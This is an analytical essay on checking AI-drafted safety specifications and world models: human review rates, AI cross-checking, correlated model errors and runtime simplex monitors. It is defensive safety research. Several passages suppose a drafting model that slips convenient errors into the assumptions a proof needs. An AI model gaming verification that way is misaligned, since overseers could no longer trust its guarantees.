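Lahiri argues that AI writes code faster than people can review it and that the share of code people carefully examine is falling quickly, but he doesn't measure this. Ammann's evidence is a single case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit for biologists by itself. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated that human engineers would have needed 2 to 17 weeks.

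Formal verification could reduce the amount that people have to read to check software, even as the volume of code grows. If a proof shows that a program meets its specification, people can read the specification instead of the program, and it may be much shorter. The number of specifications also doesn't have to grow in step with the code. Lahiri reports that one well-chosen invariant, a property that a whole module always preserves, can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

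World models are different because they have to describe the surroundings as well as the system. A drafting model can add a thousand assumptions about a city in minutes, and leaving them out isn't safer. Mistakes in specifications are also harder to correct than mistakes in code. Mistakes in code often show up when a program fails a test or annoys a user, but a program checked against a faulty specification can pass because it meets the wrong requirements.

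### Ten thousand clauses

Suppose a drafting model writes a world model and a specification with 10,000 clauses in total, and 1 per cent of the clauses are defective. If reviewers read every clause and catch 90 per cent of the defects, they miss 10.

This would be an excellent review by most standards. The drafting model got 99 per cent of the clauses right, and the review raised that to 99.9 per cent. But a single wrong assumption can make a guarantee fail. If each clause independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of still being wrong, the chance that all 10,000 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. The reviewers would have to catch more than 99 per cent of the defects to have an even chance of leaving none.

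The share of clauses that reviewers judge correctly is a misleading measure here, because someone who approved everything without reading it would judge 99 per cent of them correctly and catch no defects. Only the share of defects caught matters, and the capture-the-flag participants did worst on specifications that allowed a loss.

However, the ten remaining defects aren't equally dangerous. Some make the specification too strict, which costs usefulness but not safety. Others are in assumptions that the proof never uses. If a proof never mentions an assumption, engineers can delete the assumption and the proof is still valid, so an error in it can't affect the guarantee. A third group consists of wrong numbers that are close enough to the truth. The tank shows the last two kinds:

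| Assumption about the tank | Value in the model | Values for which the proof still works |
|---|---|---|
| Largest inflow | 5 units a minute | 5 or less |
| Outflow through the open drain | 8 units a minute | 5 or more |
| Time between readings | 1 minute | 1 minute or less |
| Delay before the valve opens | None | None |
| Capacity of the tank | 100 units | Any |

If silt cuts the drain's outflow from 8 to 6, the model is wrong but the level still never exceeds 95. If the inflow reaches 5.1, the guarantee no longer holds. A reviewer with one afternoon should therefore inspect the inlet, the clock and the valve before the drain and the tank's capacity. Software can produce a table like this by changing one value at a time and retrying the proof. This is a concrete way to direct people's attention, as Ammann wants.

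The saving could be large. Suppose the proof uses 2,000 of the 10,000 clauses, all of them assumptions, and the defects are spread evenly, so that about 20 are among those 2,000. In the time one reading of the whole draft would take, five different people could each read these clauses once. If each reader independently caught 90 per cent of the defects, the expected number left would be 20 × 0.1⁵, or 0.0002.

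That figure is far too optimistic because readers make the same mistakes. If one of the 20 defects is something everyone misreads, such as the meaning of "until", all five readers will miss it. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about backup components, whose failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. The defects are also unlikely to be spread evenly. A drafting model that had learned to produce successful proofs would tend to make convenient errors in the assumptions the proof needs, which is another reason for reviewers to concentrate on those assumptions.

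Targeting review this way works for assumptions that a proof either uses or doesn't. It works less well for a probabilistic program, where nearly every line may slightly affect the final probability. It also doesn't help with the safety specification, because the proof has to establish every clause. A weak clause is dangerous because it requires too little, and rerunning the proof with different numbers won't reveal that.

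Nobody knows what fraction of the errors in a world model its human auditors would catch, but engineers could estimate it by planting errors. Suppose they plant 50 known errors in a draft, and the reviewers find 40 of them along with 72 genuine ones. If the reviewers catch genuine errors at the same 80 per cent rate, the draft probably contained about 90 genuine errors, and about 18 remain. However, errors that somebody thought of planting are probably easier to find than genuine ones. Even so, the catch rate for planted errors would be a better measure of ARIA's auditing tools than user reviews, since the same reviewers could look for planted errors with and without a tool.

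### Clauses that nobody wrote

The 10,000 clauses are only those in the draft. A missing clause doesn't appear in any list or table of assumptions. The original model of the tank omitted the valve's delay, which has a row in the table above only because an engineer had already thought of slow valves.

The experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing what a specification leaves out. Participants most often misjudged specifications that failed to rule out blue losing. The experts who labelled GPT-4's specification for common elements "strong" had also overlooked an omission, although every clause in it was true and easy to read.

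A sample trajectory can help a reviewer notice what an incomplete world model leaves out. If she sees a tank's drain stay open for 40 minutes, she may ask where the water goes, even though the model doesn't include the nearby road. The formula "the level never exceeds 95" is much less likely to prompt that question. But someone has to select the trajectories, and the reviewer has to know what is around the tank.

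If reviewers read the draft first, it will shape what they think of, and the affirmation bias suggests that they'll tend to accept it. They could instead list what could go wrong before they see the draft, then check the draft for each item. A list of a hundred dangers takes a few hours to write, whatever the length of the draft. An operator who knows that the valve sticks in winter would list that problem, though she might never have objected to a model that left it out.

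ARIA's elicitation tools could collect such lists from many people, including those who would never read a formal model. The farmer under the drain can say that his field floods without understanding STL. But someone has to invite him, and a drafting model that left him out of the specification could also leave him out when it suggests whom to ask.

### Readable models of people

Some parts of the world are hard to describe in a form people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in models of human behaviour. A short list of rules about how people react is easy to audit but predicts badly, while a neural network trained on millions of reactions may predict much better without anyone being able to explain why.

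A grid operator shows what is at stake. Suppose that on a cold evening the grid is short of 300 megawatts, and the operator can ask households to use less electricity. If every household complied fully, they would save 1,000 megawatts. The operator has two models of how people respond:

- The readable model is one rule, taken from past appeals: households deliver at least 10 per cent of the possible saving. This guarantees 100 megawatts, so the operator must keep 200 megawatts of power stations in reserve.
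- The neural network predicts that households will deliver 35 per cent, or 350 megawatts. On this prediction the operator needs no reserve.

If households deliver 15 per cent, they save 150 megawatts. With the readable rule, the saving and the reserve come to 350 megawatts, which is enough. With the network's prediction, the grid is 150 megawatts short and some households lose power. But if the network is right, the operator who followed the readable rule has paid for 200 megawatts of unneeded reserve.

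The readable rule is therefore less accurate but still sound, and it can be audited, though it requires extra reserve. An operator can also use both, basing the guarantee on the rule and using the network only for decisions that can't break the guarantee, such as which households to ask first. If the guarantee depended on the network, engineers would have to show that its predictions hold on evenings unlike any in its training data.

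The rule might be wrong too, since people may respond differently to the tenth appeal in a month than to the first, but an engineer can see the 10 per cent and raise that objection. Giving up accuracy for readability is worthwhile only if people understand the readable version, and the capture-the-flag results make this doubtful for anything longer than a few lines. A decision tree about human behaviour with hundreds of branches could easily be less accurate than a neural network and still too complicated for reviewers to judge. Giving up accuracy makes much more sense for a single lower limit, which a grid engineer can compare with the records of past appeals.

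## Using several AI systems to check one another's drafts

Human reviewers are slow, and in experiments they tended to approve specifications they should have rejected. Proponents of guaranteed safe AI therefore also want AI systems to review drafts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose new specifications, criticize proposed ones and produce cases where two candidates differ. How useful this is depends on how often one system catches what another has missed.

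### Comparing drafts with a solver

Suppose two AI systems draft a rule for the water tank from the same request. Draft A requires that the level never exceed 95. Draft B requires that it never exceed 95 and never fall below 20. An engineer can have a solver search for a history that A accepts and B rejects, and for one that B accepts and A rejects.

The first search returns a history in which the level drops to 10. The second finds nothing because B is the stricter rule. The comparison uses no learned system. The engineer can then ask the fire service whether a level of 10 is acceptable.

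If both drafts omit the reserve, the solver correctly reports that they are equivalent, and nobody consults the fire service. The drafts also have to use the same terms. If one limits the water level and the other limits the number of people injured, the solver can't compare them until somebody models how an overflow injures people, and an AI system may write that model too.

An AI critic receives the request and one draft, and looks for faults. Its most useful output is a specific history that the draft accepts but shouldn't, because a solver can confirm that the draft accepts it and a person can decide whether it should. A mistaken objection takes the reviewers a few minutes to dismiss. A report of no faults is harder to interpret, because the draft may be good or the critic may have the same blind spot as the drafting model. If the drafting model left something out because of values it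 acquired in training, a critic with the same training might let the omission pass for the same reason.

### Translating the formula back

In back-translation, a model that has not seen the original request translates a formula into ordinary language, and someone compares the result with the request. This can expose errors such as a formula that limits a level only at some moment in the next hour, when the request was for the limit to hold throughout the hour.

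The names in a formula can hide errors when the formula is translated back into plain language. If the drafting model calls its limit "safe level", the translation may read "the tank stays at a safe level", which matches the request whatever the number is. Engineers can avoid this by replacing the names with neutral ones before translation. But someone still has to notice what the translation leaves out, and language models are poor at this, as an experiment with an older model showed.

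### Clover

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) combines these methods into a filter for AI-written programs. It accepts a program only if its code, its formal contract and its English description all agree. GPT-4 tries to rebuild one part from another, for example the contract from the description, and Clover compares the rebuilt part with the original. Clover checks five of the six directions between the three parts this way. For the sixth, the Dafny verifier checks that the code meets the contract.

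Dafny tries to prove that two contracts are equivalent, a test program compares two pieces of code by running them on five inputs, and GPT-4 judges whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

Sun and colleagues tested Clover on 60 short textbook programs. It accepted 45 of them, or 52 when each check was allowed up to ten attempts. They also made four faulty variants of each program by changing one or two of its parts. All 240 variants passed the Dafny verifier, but Clover accepted none. Clover also found six faulty entries in a human-written collection.

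The table compares two of the checks, with ten attempts each, on the faulty variants.

| What Sun and colleagues changed | Rejected when GPT-4 rebuilt the contract and Dafny compared | Rejected when GPT-4 rebuilt the description and compared it too |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 90% | 57% |
| Contract, made weaker | 100% | 22% |
| Contract and description, both made weaker | 50% | 7% |
| Code and contract | 100% | 45% |

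GPT-4 tended to accept two descriptions if they didn't contradict each other, and it often overlooked missing information, which is the most dangerous kind of defect in a safety specification. The Dafny check did much better because a proof of equivalence fails if one contract leaves out a clause that matters.

Sun and colleagues did not test programs whose code, contract and description were all wrong. If the same misreading shaped all three, they would agree and Clover would probably accept them. Clover also requires a description precise enough to determine a single correct output for every input. A gatekeeper's specification would start from a conversation with stakeholders, and the drafting model might well write both the summary of that conversation and the formula, so one misreading could affect both.

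Many of Clover's false rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny. Newer models are better at this, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 have written contracts that verified for 108 of 110 Dafny programs. But better syntax does not help detect a mistake that the code, description and formal annotations share. In 2026, Lahiri still treated validating specifications as an open problem and listed cross-checking these three as one of several signals that researchers need to combine.

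### When agreement is evidence

Suppose two AI systems draft the same clause, each gets it right 70 per cent of the time, and a solver finds their drafts equivalent. The chance that the agreed draft is right depends on whether the systems tend to fail on the same clauses and whether they make the same mistake when both fail.

| How the errors are related | Both right | Both wrong in the same way | Chance that an agreed draft is right |
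|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are independent, and 10% of double failures match | 49% | 0.9% | 98% |
| Failures are independent, and 60% of double failures match | 49% | 5.4% | 90% |
| Both fail on 25% of clauses, and 60% of double failures match | 65% | 15% | 81% |
| Both always fail on the same clauses in the same way | 70% | 30% | 70% |

In the last row, the two systems agree every time, and the second draft adds no information. A user who judged pairs by how often they agreed would rate this pair highest, even though it is the least useful for checking drafts.

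### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from one specification and did not communicate between universities. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers ran it on a million random ones. The versions failed together significantly more often than independence would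 predict. Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that they had examined only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

Independently written drafts can fail together because some cases are harder than others. Suppose a drafting model misses 1 per cent of the hazards in a power grid on average. If all hazards are equally hard to spot, two independent drafts both miss a given hazard 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 in 10,000. But if 98 per cent of the hazards are obvious and each draft misses the other 2 per cent half the time, the average is still 1 per cent, and both drafts miss a hazard 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 of the time, or 1 in 200. In general, the chance that both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance in the miss rate across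 hazards, which is zero only if every hazard is equally hard.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. On the million random cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs from different agents and in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs.

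Most of these failures came from one piece of geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, even though a smaller circle can contain some triangles. Students also made mistakes with this geometry in 1986, so replacing an AI reviewer with a human one may not make the errors independent either. Another group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure an angle.

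Voting still reduced the mean number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and voting easily removes the errors of a lone outlier. Voting can't remove a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst group had 419 failures. Eighteen programs had each failed on between 100 and 1,000 inputs, and 31 per cent of all possible groups of three contain at least two of them. If those 18 programs shared one mistake, those groups would all fail, which would be close to the 32 per cent of groups that failed at least once.

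### Language models that give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with 71 models, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

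Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer. An AI critic that misreads "harmed" as the drafting model did would likewise approve the draft.

Kim's team found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which is a reason to doubt that progress in AI will solve the problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems and found that the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The studies measured different things, since Kim's team checked whether two wrong answers matched and Nogueira's team checked whether two programs failed the same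 tests. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear whether failures now overlap more or less as models improve.

Voting still performed poorly overall in the study by Nogueira and colleagues. Groups of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. Groups from a single model achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Safety specifications matter most in extreme conditions, so second opinions would have to be most independent there.

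A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 per cent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

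That last figure suggests that a group of drafts is better used to find disagreements than to take a majority vote. A vote discards the one correct draft when the rest agree on an error. If a person instead reviews every clause on which the drafts differ, only errors shared by all the drafts go unflagged. The reviewer would have to settle a great many disagreements and know the right answers, but would at least see which clauses to question.

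### Choosing a second reviewer

In the earlier example of a 10,000-clause draft with 100 defects, the first reviewer catches 90 and misses ten. An independent second reviewer that also catches 90 per cent would catch nine of those ten and leave one. A second reviewer that misses 60 per cent of what the first one missed would leave six. If every available model overlooks those six, adding a third and a fourth reviewer would not reduce the number.

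The 60 per cent here is an assumption. The figure from Kim and colleagues is the share of wrong answers that match, and nobody has measured how many specification defects two AI reviewers both miss.

If the second reviewer in this example missed only those six defects, it would catch 94 of the 100 on its own, compared with the independent reviewer's 90. But it would leave six times as many defects when used after the first reviewer. Engineers should therefore choose a second reviewer whose misses overlap as little as possible with the first one's. They could estimate the overlap by planting defects in a draft, giving it to each reviewer separately and counting the defects that both miss.

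### What diversity can buy

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors only slightly, on the evidence of Kim and colleagues. After they allowed for accuracy and other factors, two models from the same company gave matching wrong answers only about 7 percentage points more often than two models from different companies on one set of questions, and 2 points more often on the other. Most of the correlation in errors therefore remains when the models come from different companies. Models sold under different names may also be less diverse than they appear. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

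Changing the instructions barely reduces shared failures. Nogueira and colleagues asked models for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach, and failures overlapped about as much between solutions written under different instructions as between solutions written under the same one. Changing the programming language reduced the overlap slightly, and changing the model reduced it most.

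Giving the systems different sources of information would probably help more than using different models. One system could draft a tank's world model from engineering manuals, another from the operator's maintenance records, and a third from interviews with people who live nearby. The records might reveal a sticking valve, and the interviews a flooded road. Even copies of one model could then find different problems.

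Solvers and proof checkers are the most reliable addition because they don't share a language model's tendencies. A solver will find that one contract lacks a clause that another contains, even if the shorter one sounds natural, but it can check only the formulas it receives.

Comparing drafts from several AI systems does not catch a mistake in the sources they all learned from. For example, before anyone had found the flaw in the Wi-Fi handshake, models from three companies would all have learned from texts that did not mention it. Adding more systems also does not help when a request is ambiguous and every system interprets it in the usual way. If "doing nothing" normally means leaving the controls alone, five systems may all define "DoNothing" as keeping the drain shut, and comparing their drafts will not reveal the danger to people in the street below.

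### How much still rests on learned judgement

Cross-checking reduces the dependence on learned judgement but does not remove it. With one drafting model, safety requires that the model get each important clause right or that people notice when it doesn't. With several, only one model has to get each clause right, as long as somebody acts on the disagreement. This protects well against random slips. It protects much less against the failures that led people to want proofs, in which learned systems behave wrongly in unfamiliar cases, because those cases tend to be hard for all the models.

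The benefit is also hard to quantify in a guarantee. Suppose that each of two drafts has a 1 in 1,000 chance of omitting a hazard that would injure someone. If the omissions were independent, the chance that both drafts omit the hazard would be 1 in a million, far below ARIA's ceiling of 1 in 10,000. But if the second draft shares 60 per cent of the first one's omissions, that chance is 6 in 10,000, six times the ceiling.

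Testing can't show which figure is right when the risks are this small. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures in software that must be extremely reliable. To show with 95 per cent confidence that two drafts share an omission less than once in a million cases, engineers would need about 3 million test cases with known answers and no shared omission in any of them. Without such evidence, engineers can use AI reviewers' objections to improve a draft, but a lack of objections gives them no sound basis for lowering the stated risk.

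## Checking the world model while the system runs

Reviewers and AI critics look for mistakes in a world model before anyone relies on it. The last safeguard proponents offer operates after approval, in case everyone missed a mistake. While the controller runs, a monitor compares sensor readings with the proof's assumptions. If the two disagree, a simpler backup controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend both the monitor and the backup controller, and Ammann kept run-time monitoring in ARIA's 2026 thesis as "defense-in-depth", an extra layer of protection behind the proof.

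### The simplex design

Engineers usually build the switch to a backup with the simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper that Crenshaw (2008) summarizes. It has three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simple backup controller with a safety proof, and a decision module that chooses between them. The same steps repeat in every control cycle:

1. The high-performance controller proposes an action.
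2. The decision module uses the world model to predict the worst state that the action could lead to by the next cycle.
3. It checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the backup acts instead.
5. The backup stays in control until the system is well away from danger.

Step 3 checks whether the predicted state is recoverable, meaning that the backup can keep the system within its limits from then on. This is stricter than checking that the state itself is acceptable. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the module accepts only actions that lead to recoverable states, the system stays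 in recoverable states whatever the high-performance controller proposes.

Engineers can therefore replace the high-performance controller with a more capable AI system without repeating the proof. The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the design to controllers in which large general-purpose AI models plan and help build the world model.

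Even the backup can be a learned system. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design, proved safe, that uses run-time checks instead of proving the backup safe in advance. The backup proposes a plan that ends in a safe state, and the system keeps the latest plan that passed the check. If the next plan fails the check, the system follows the stored one. In a case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though they sometimes issued unsafe commands.

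The decision module has to work in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If an operating system crash stops the module, the system loses that protection.

### The slow drain

The water tank's drain takes three minutes to respond, and the level must not exceed 95. Suppose an AI controller tries to store as much water as possible for fires, and the backup's only action is to open the drain. Up to 15 units can arrive between the backup's command and when the drain opens, so with the drain shut, a level is recoverable only if it is 80 or lower. A level of 90 is within the limit but not recoverable.

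When the AI controller proposes to keep the drain shut for another minute, up to 5 more units can arrive before the next reading. The module therefore accepts the proposal only at a reading of 75 or lower, since 75 + 5 + 15 = 95. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this kind of margin, the fastest possible change multiplied by the length of a step, as a common technique. The new proof covers any controller, whereas the proof for the corrected tank controller, which also opened the drain at 75, covered only that controller.

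If the module handed back control as soon as the reading fell to 75, the AI controller would shut the drain, the level would rise again, and the valve would keep opening and closing. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) avoids this kind of repeated switching by making the system wait before it switches back. The tank's backup could keep the drain open until the reading is 60 or lower. The valve closes slowly, so on a dry day the level could then fall to about 28, still above the 20 units the fire service needs.

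For the tank, one number describes the recoverable states. For a complex system, these states are hard to calculate, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the usual methods may find only a small part of them, in which case the backup takes over much earlier than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that find more of them by calculating during operation, but the calculation needs computing power that a small onboard computer may not have.

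### Comparing the model with the readings

In step 2, the decision module assumes the world model is true, but a separate monitor can test it. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that generates monitors from a verified model, along with a proof that each monitor is correct. These monitors check whether the system as a whole behaves as the model allows. In the tank, the level must rise by 0 to 5 units in a minute with the drain shut, and fall by 3 to 8 with the drain open. Any other change means the model or a sensor is wrong.

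The monitor can detect a mismatch with the model from the tank's level alone, whatever the cause. Silt, a slow valve and a second tank on the same pipe all make the level fall more slowly than the model allows. Reviewers would have had to think of each cause separately.

But the alarm can come too late. The original controller opens the drain at 90, and its model has no valve delay. On a quiet day, with 1 unit arriving each minute, the reading goes from 90 to 91 after the command to open, although the model predicts 87 or lower. The level peaks at 93, and engineers learn about the delay without an overflow. On a wet day, with 5 units arriving each minute, the next reading is 95. The monitor raises the alarm, but the controller has already ordered the drain to open, and nothing else can lower the level. The tank overflows soon after the second minute.

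Monitoring therefore works best when an error first appears in mild conditions, but some errors stay hidden until the worst moment. While the drain is shut, for example, readings can't confirm that it removes 8 units a minute, so silt could build up unnoticed for months unless somebody opens the drain on dry days to check.

*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose sensors only partly reveal the true state. Sensor errors create another trade-off, between detecting small violations and detecting them quickly. If the tank's sensor can be wrong by 1 unit either way, a true rise of 5 can appear as 7. A monitor that accepts measured rises up to 7 may miss an inflow of 7 in the first minute. Comparing readings ten minutes apart would expose any steady inflow above 5.4, but ten minutes may be too long to wait.

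Probabilities are harder still to check, because no single day contradicts the claim that storms come on 1 day in 100. Three storms in ten days would be strong evidence against it, since the chance of that is about 1 in 9,000 if the claim is true and storms are independent. *Alignment Monitoring* (2025) estimates a model's average accuracy from individual outcomes ("alignment" here means the match between a model and reality). But nobody could check a probability ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year this way within the tank's working life.

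### False alarms

The best-documented case is a system for human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters. It predicts whether a recovery manoeuvre would still clear the ground and flies the manoeuvre at the last moment. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

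Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers measured when pilots would pull up, and decided that a recovery was not a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Test pilots trusted the system more once they knew it was 98 per cent reliable. The problem is easier for lifts, because a door that reopens for no reason delays passengers by only a few seconds.

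Those figures don't carry over to a monitor of an AI-written world model, whose false alarm and miss rates would have to be measured where it will run. Even small error rates matter because monitors check so often. A monitor that checks the tank every minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks will raise about 53 a year. If the model fails twice a year, about 96 per cent of the alarms are false. Each alarm hands control to a less capable backup, so operators would be tempted to loosen the monitor, which would then miss more real failures.

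### Letting people do anything within a set

Over-approximation also reduces alarms, because readings rarely contradict a model that allows a wide range. At the slow drain, the price of a wider range is stored water:

| Inflow that the model allows | Highest reading at which the drain may stay shut |
|---|---|
| Up to 5 units a minute | 75 |
| Up to 7 | 67 |
| Up to 8 | 63 |
| Up to 9 for at most 30 minutes, then up to 5 | 33 |
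| Up to 9 with no time limit | None |

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest sets of possible behaviours for people, which work the same way. The sets carry no probabilities, so nobody has to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road.

Suppose a self-driving car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and passes people who stand 2 metres from its path. From a speed of v metres per second, it stops in v/5 seconds. If people in the world model can move in any direction at up to s metres per second, someone could be in front of the car after 2/s seconds. Ignoring reaction time, the car is sure to stop in time if v is at most 10/s. If people walk at up to 2 metres per second, the car can drive at 5 metres per second, or 18 kilometres an hour. If they may sprint at up to 6 metres per second, it can drive at only 6 kilometres an hour, which is so slow that hardly anyone would buy it.

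A drafting model biased towards convenient assumptions would therefore include only a small set of possible behaviours, probably based on recordings. A maximum pedestrian speed that covers 99.9 per cent of recorded pedestrians leaves out one in a thousand, who may be a child running after a ball. Behaviour can also change after the recordings are made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that human drivers may drive more aggressively around autonomous vehicles once they get used to sharing the road with them. A monitor could detect a pedestrian who moves faster than the model's limit, and the car could brake, but the guarantee would no longer cover that pedestrian.

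### Approval that expires

If approval lasts only a limited time, the world model also needs to be accurate only for that time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a system should shut down or move to a safe mode if nobody has verified it again by the deadline. For example, a forecast can support the claim that inflow will stay below 5 for the next six hours, but not the claim that it always will.

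The certificate must also cover the state in which the period ends. A controller could keep the level at or below 95 for an hour but finish at exactly 95 with the drain shut, and in heavy rain the tank would then overflow before the drain could open. Hobbs and colleagues describe a check that prevents this by requiring the planned course to stay within the limits throughout and end in a state from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. Under this check, the tank's level would have to be 80 or lower at the end of the hour if the drain is shut.

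Expiry means that the proof search starts again for each period, and if the search runs out of time, the system stops even if nothing is wrong. Short periods also make slow harm easier to miss. A water treatment controller that gradually corrodes lead pipes could pass a daily check for years if the specification counted only injuries that occurred that day.

### Harm that a monitor misses or catches too late

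A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure. The tank's sensor measures the water level, so the flooded road under the drain never sets off an alarm. Generating the monitor from the world model doesn't help, because the model doesn't include the road and so the monitor won't check it. A telephone line for residents would work better, since they can report a flooded road whether or not the model includes it.

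The goal a monitor checks can also be too narrow. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing filters for vehicles focus on local safety, such as avoiding collisions, and adds a check that each command leaves the whole mission feasible.

Other harm is done before any sensor could detect it. Once a processor has leaked a secret key, or somebody has released a pathogen made by a DNA synthesizer, a backup controller can no longer prevent the harm. Only a check before the action can, and that check relies on the world model's prediction.

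Some systems have no safe state to retreat to. Dalrymple and colleagues note that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup controller may fly a holding circle, which is safe only until the fuel runs low. Shutting down a power grid is itself an accident. The tank has no safe state either in an endless storm of 9 units a minute.

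### The backup's own world model

The backup's safety proof also assumes a model. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a system's behavior so that the original simplex design no longer works. If silt cuts the drain's outflow to 4 units a minute, the tank overflows in heavy rain even though its backup opens the drain as the proof requires.

Proponents' partial answer is to give the backup weaker assumptions than the main controller. In Dalrymple's revised thesis, the backup gives up performance for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this to self-driving cars, where the backup would also have a smaller specification to meet. In the tank example, the main proof might assume an inflow of at most 5, while the backup's proof allows up to 8. If the inflow reached 7, the main proof would no longer apply, but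 the backup would still hold the level at or below 95.

However, the wider allowance applies all the time, because the decision module has to switch to the backup while the backup can still cope. With a limit of 8, it must switch above a reading of 63 instead of 75, even in dry weather, so the town stores less water for fires. Somebody also has to choose the limit of 8, and if the same drafting model wrote both limits from the same ten dry years of records, both could be too low.
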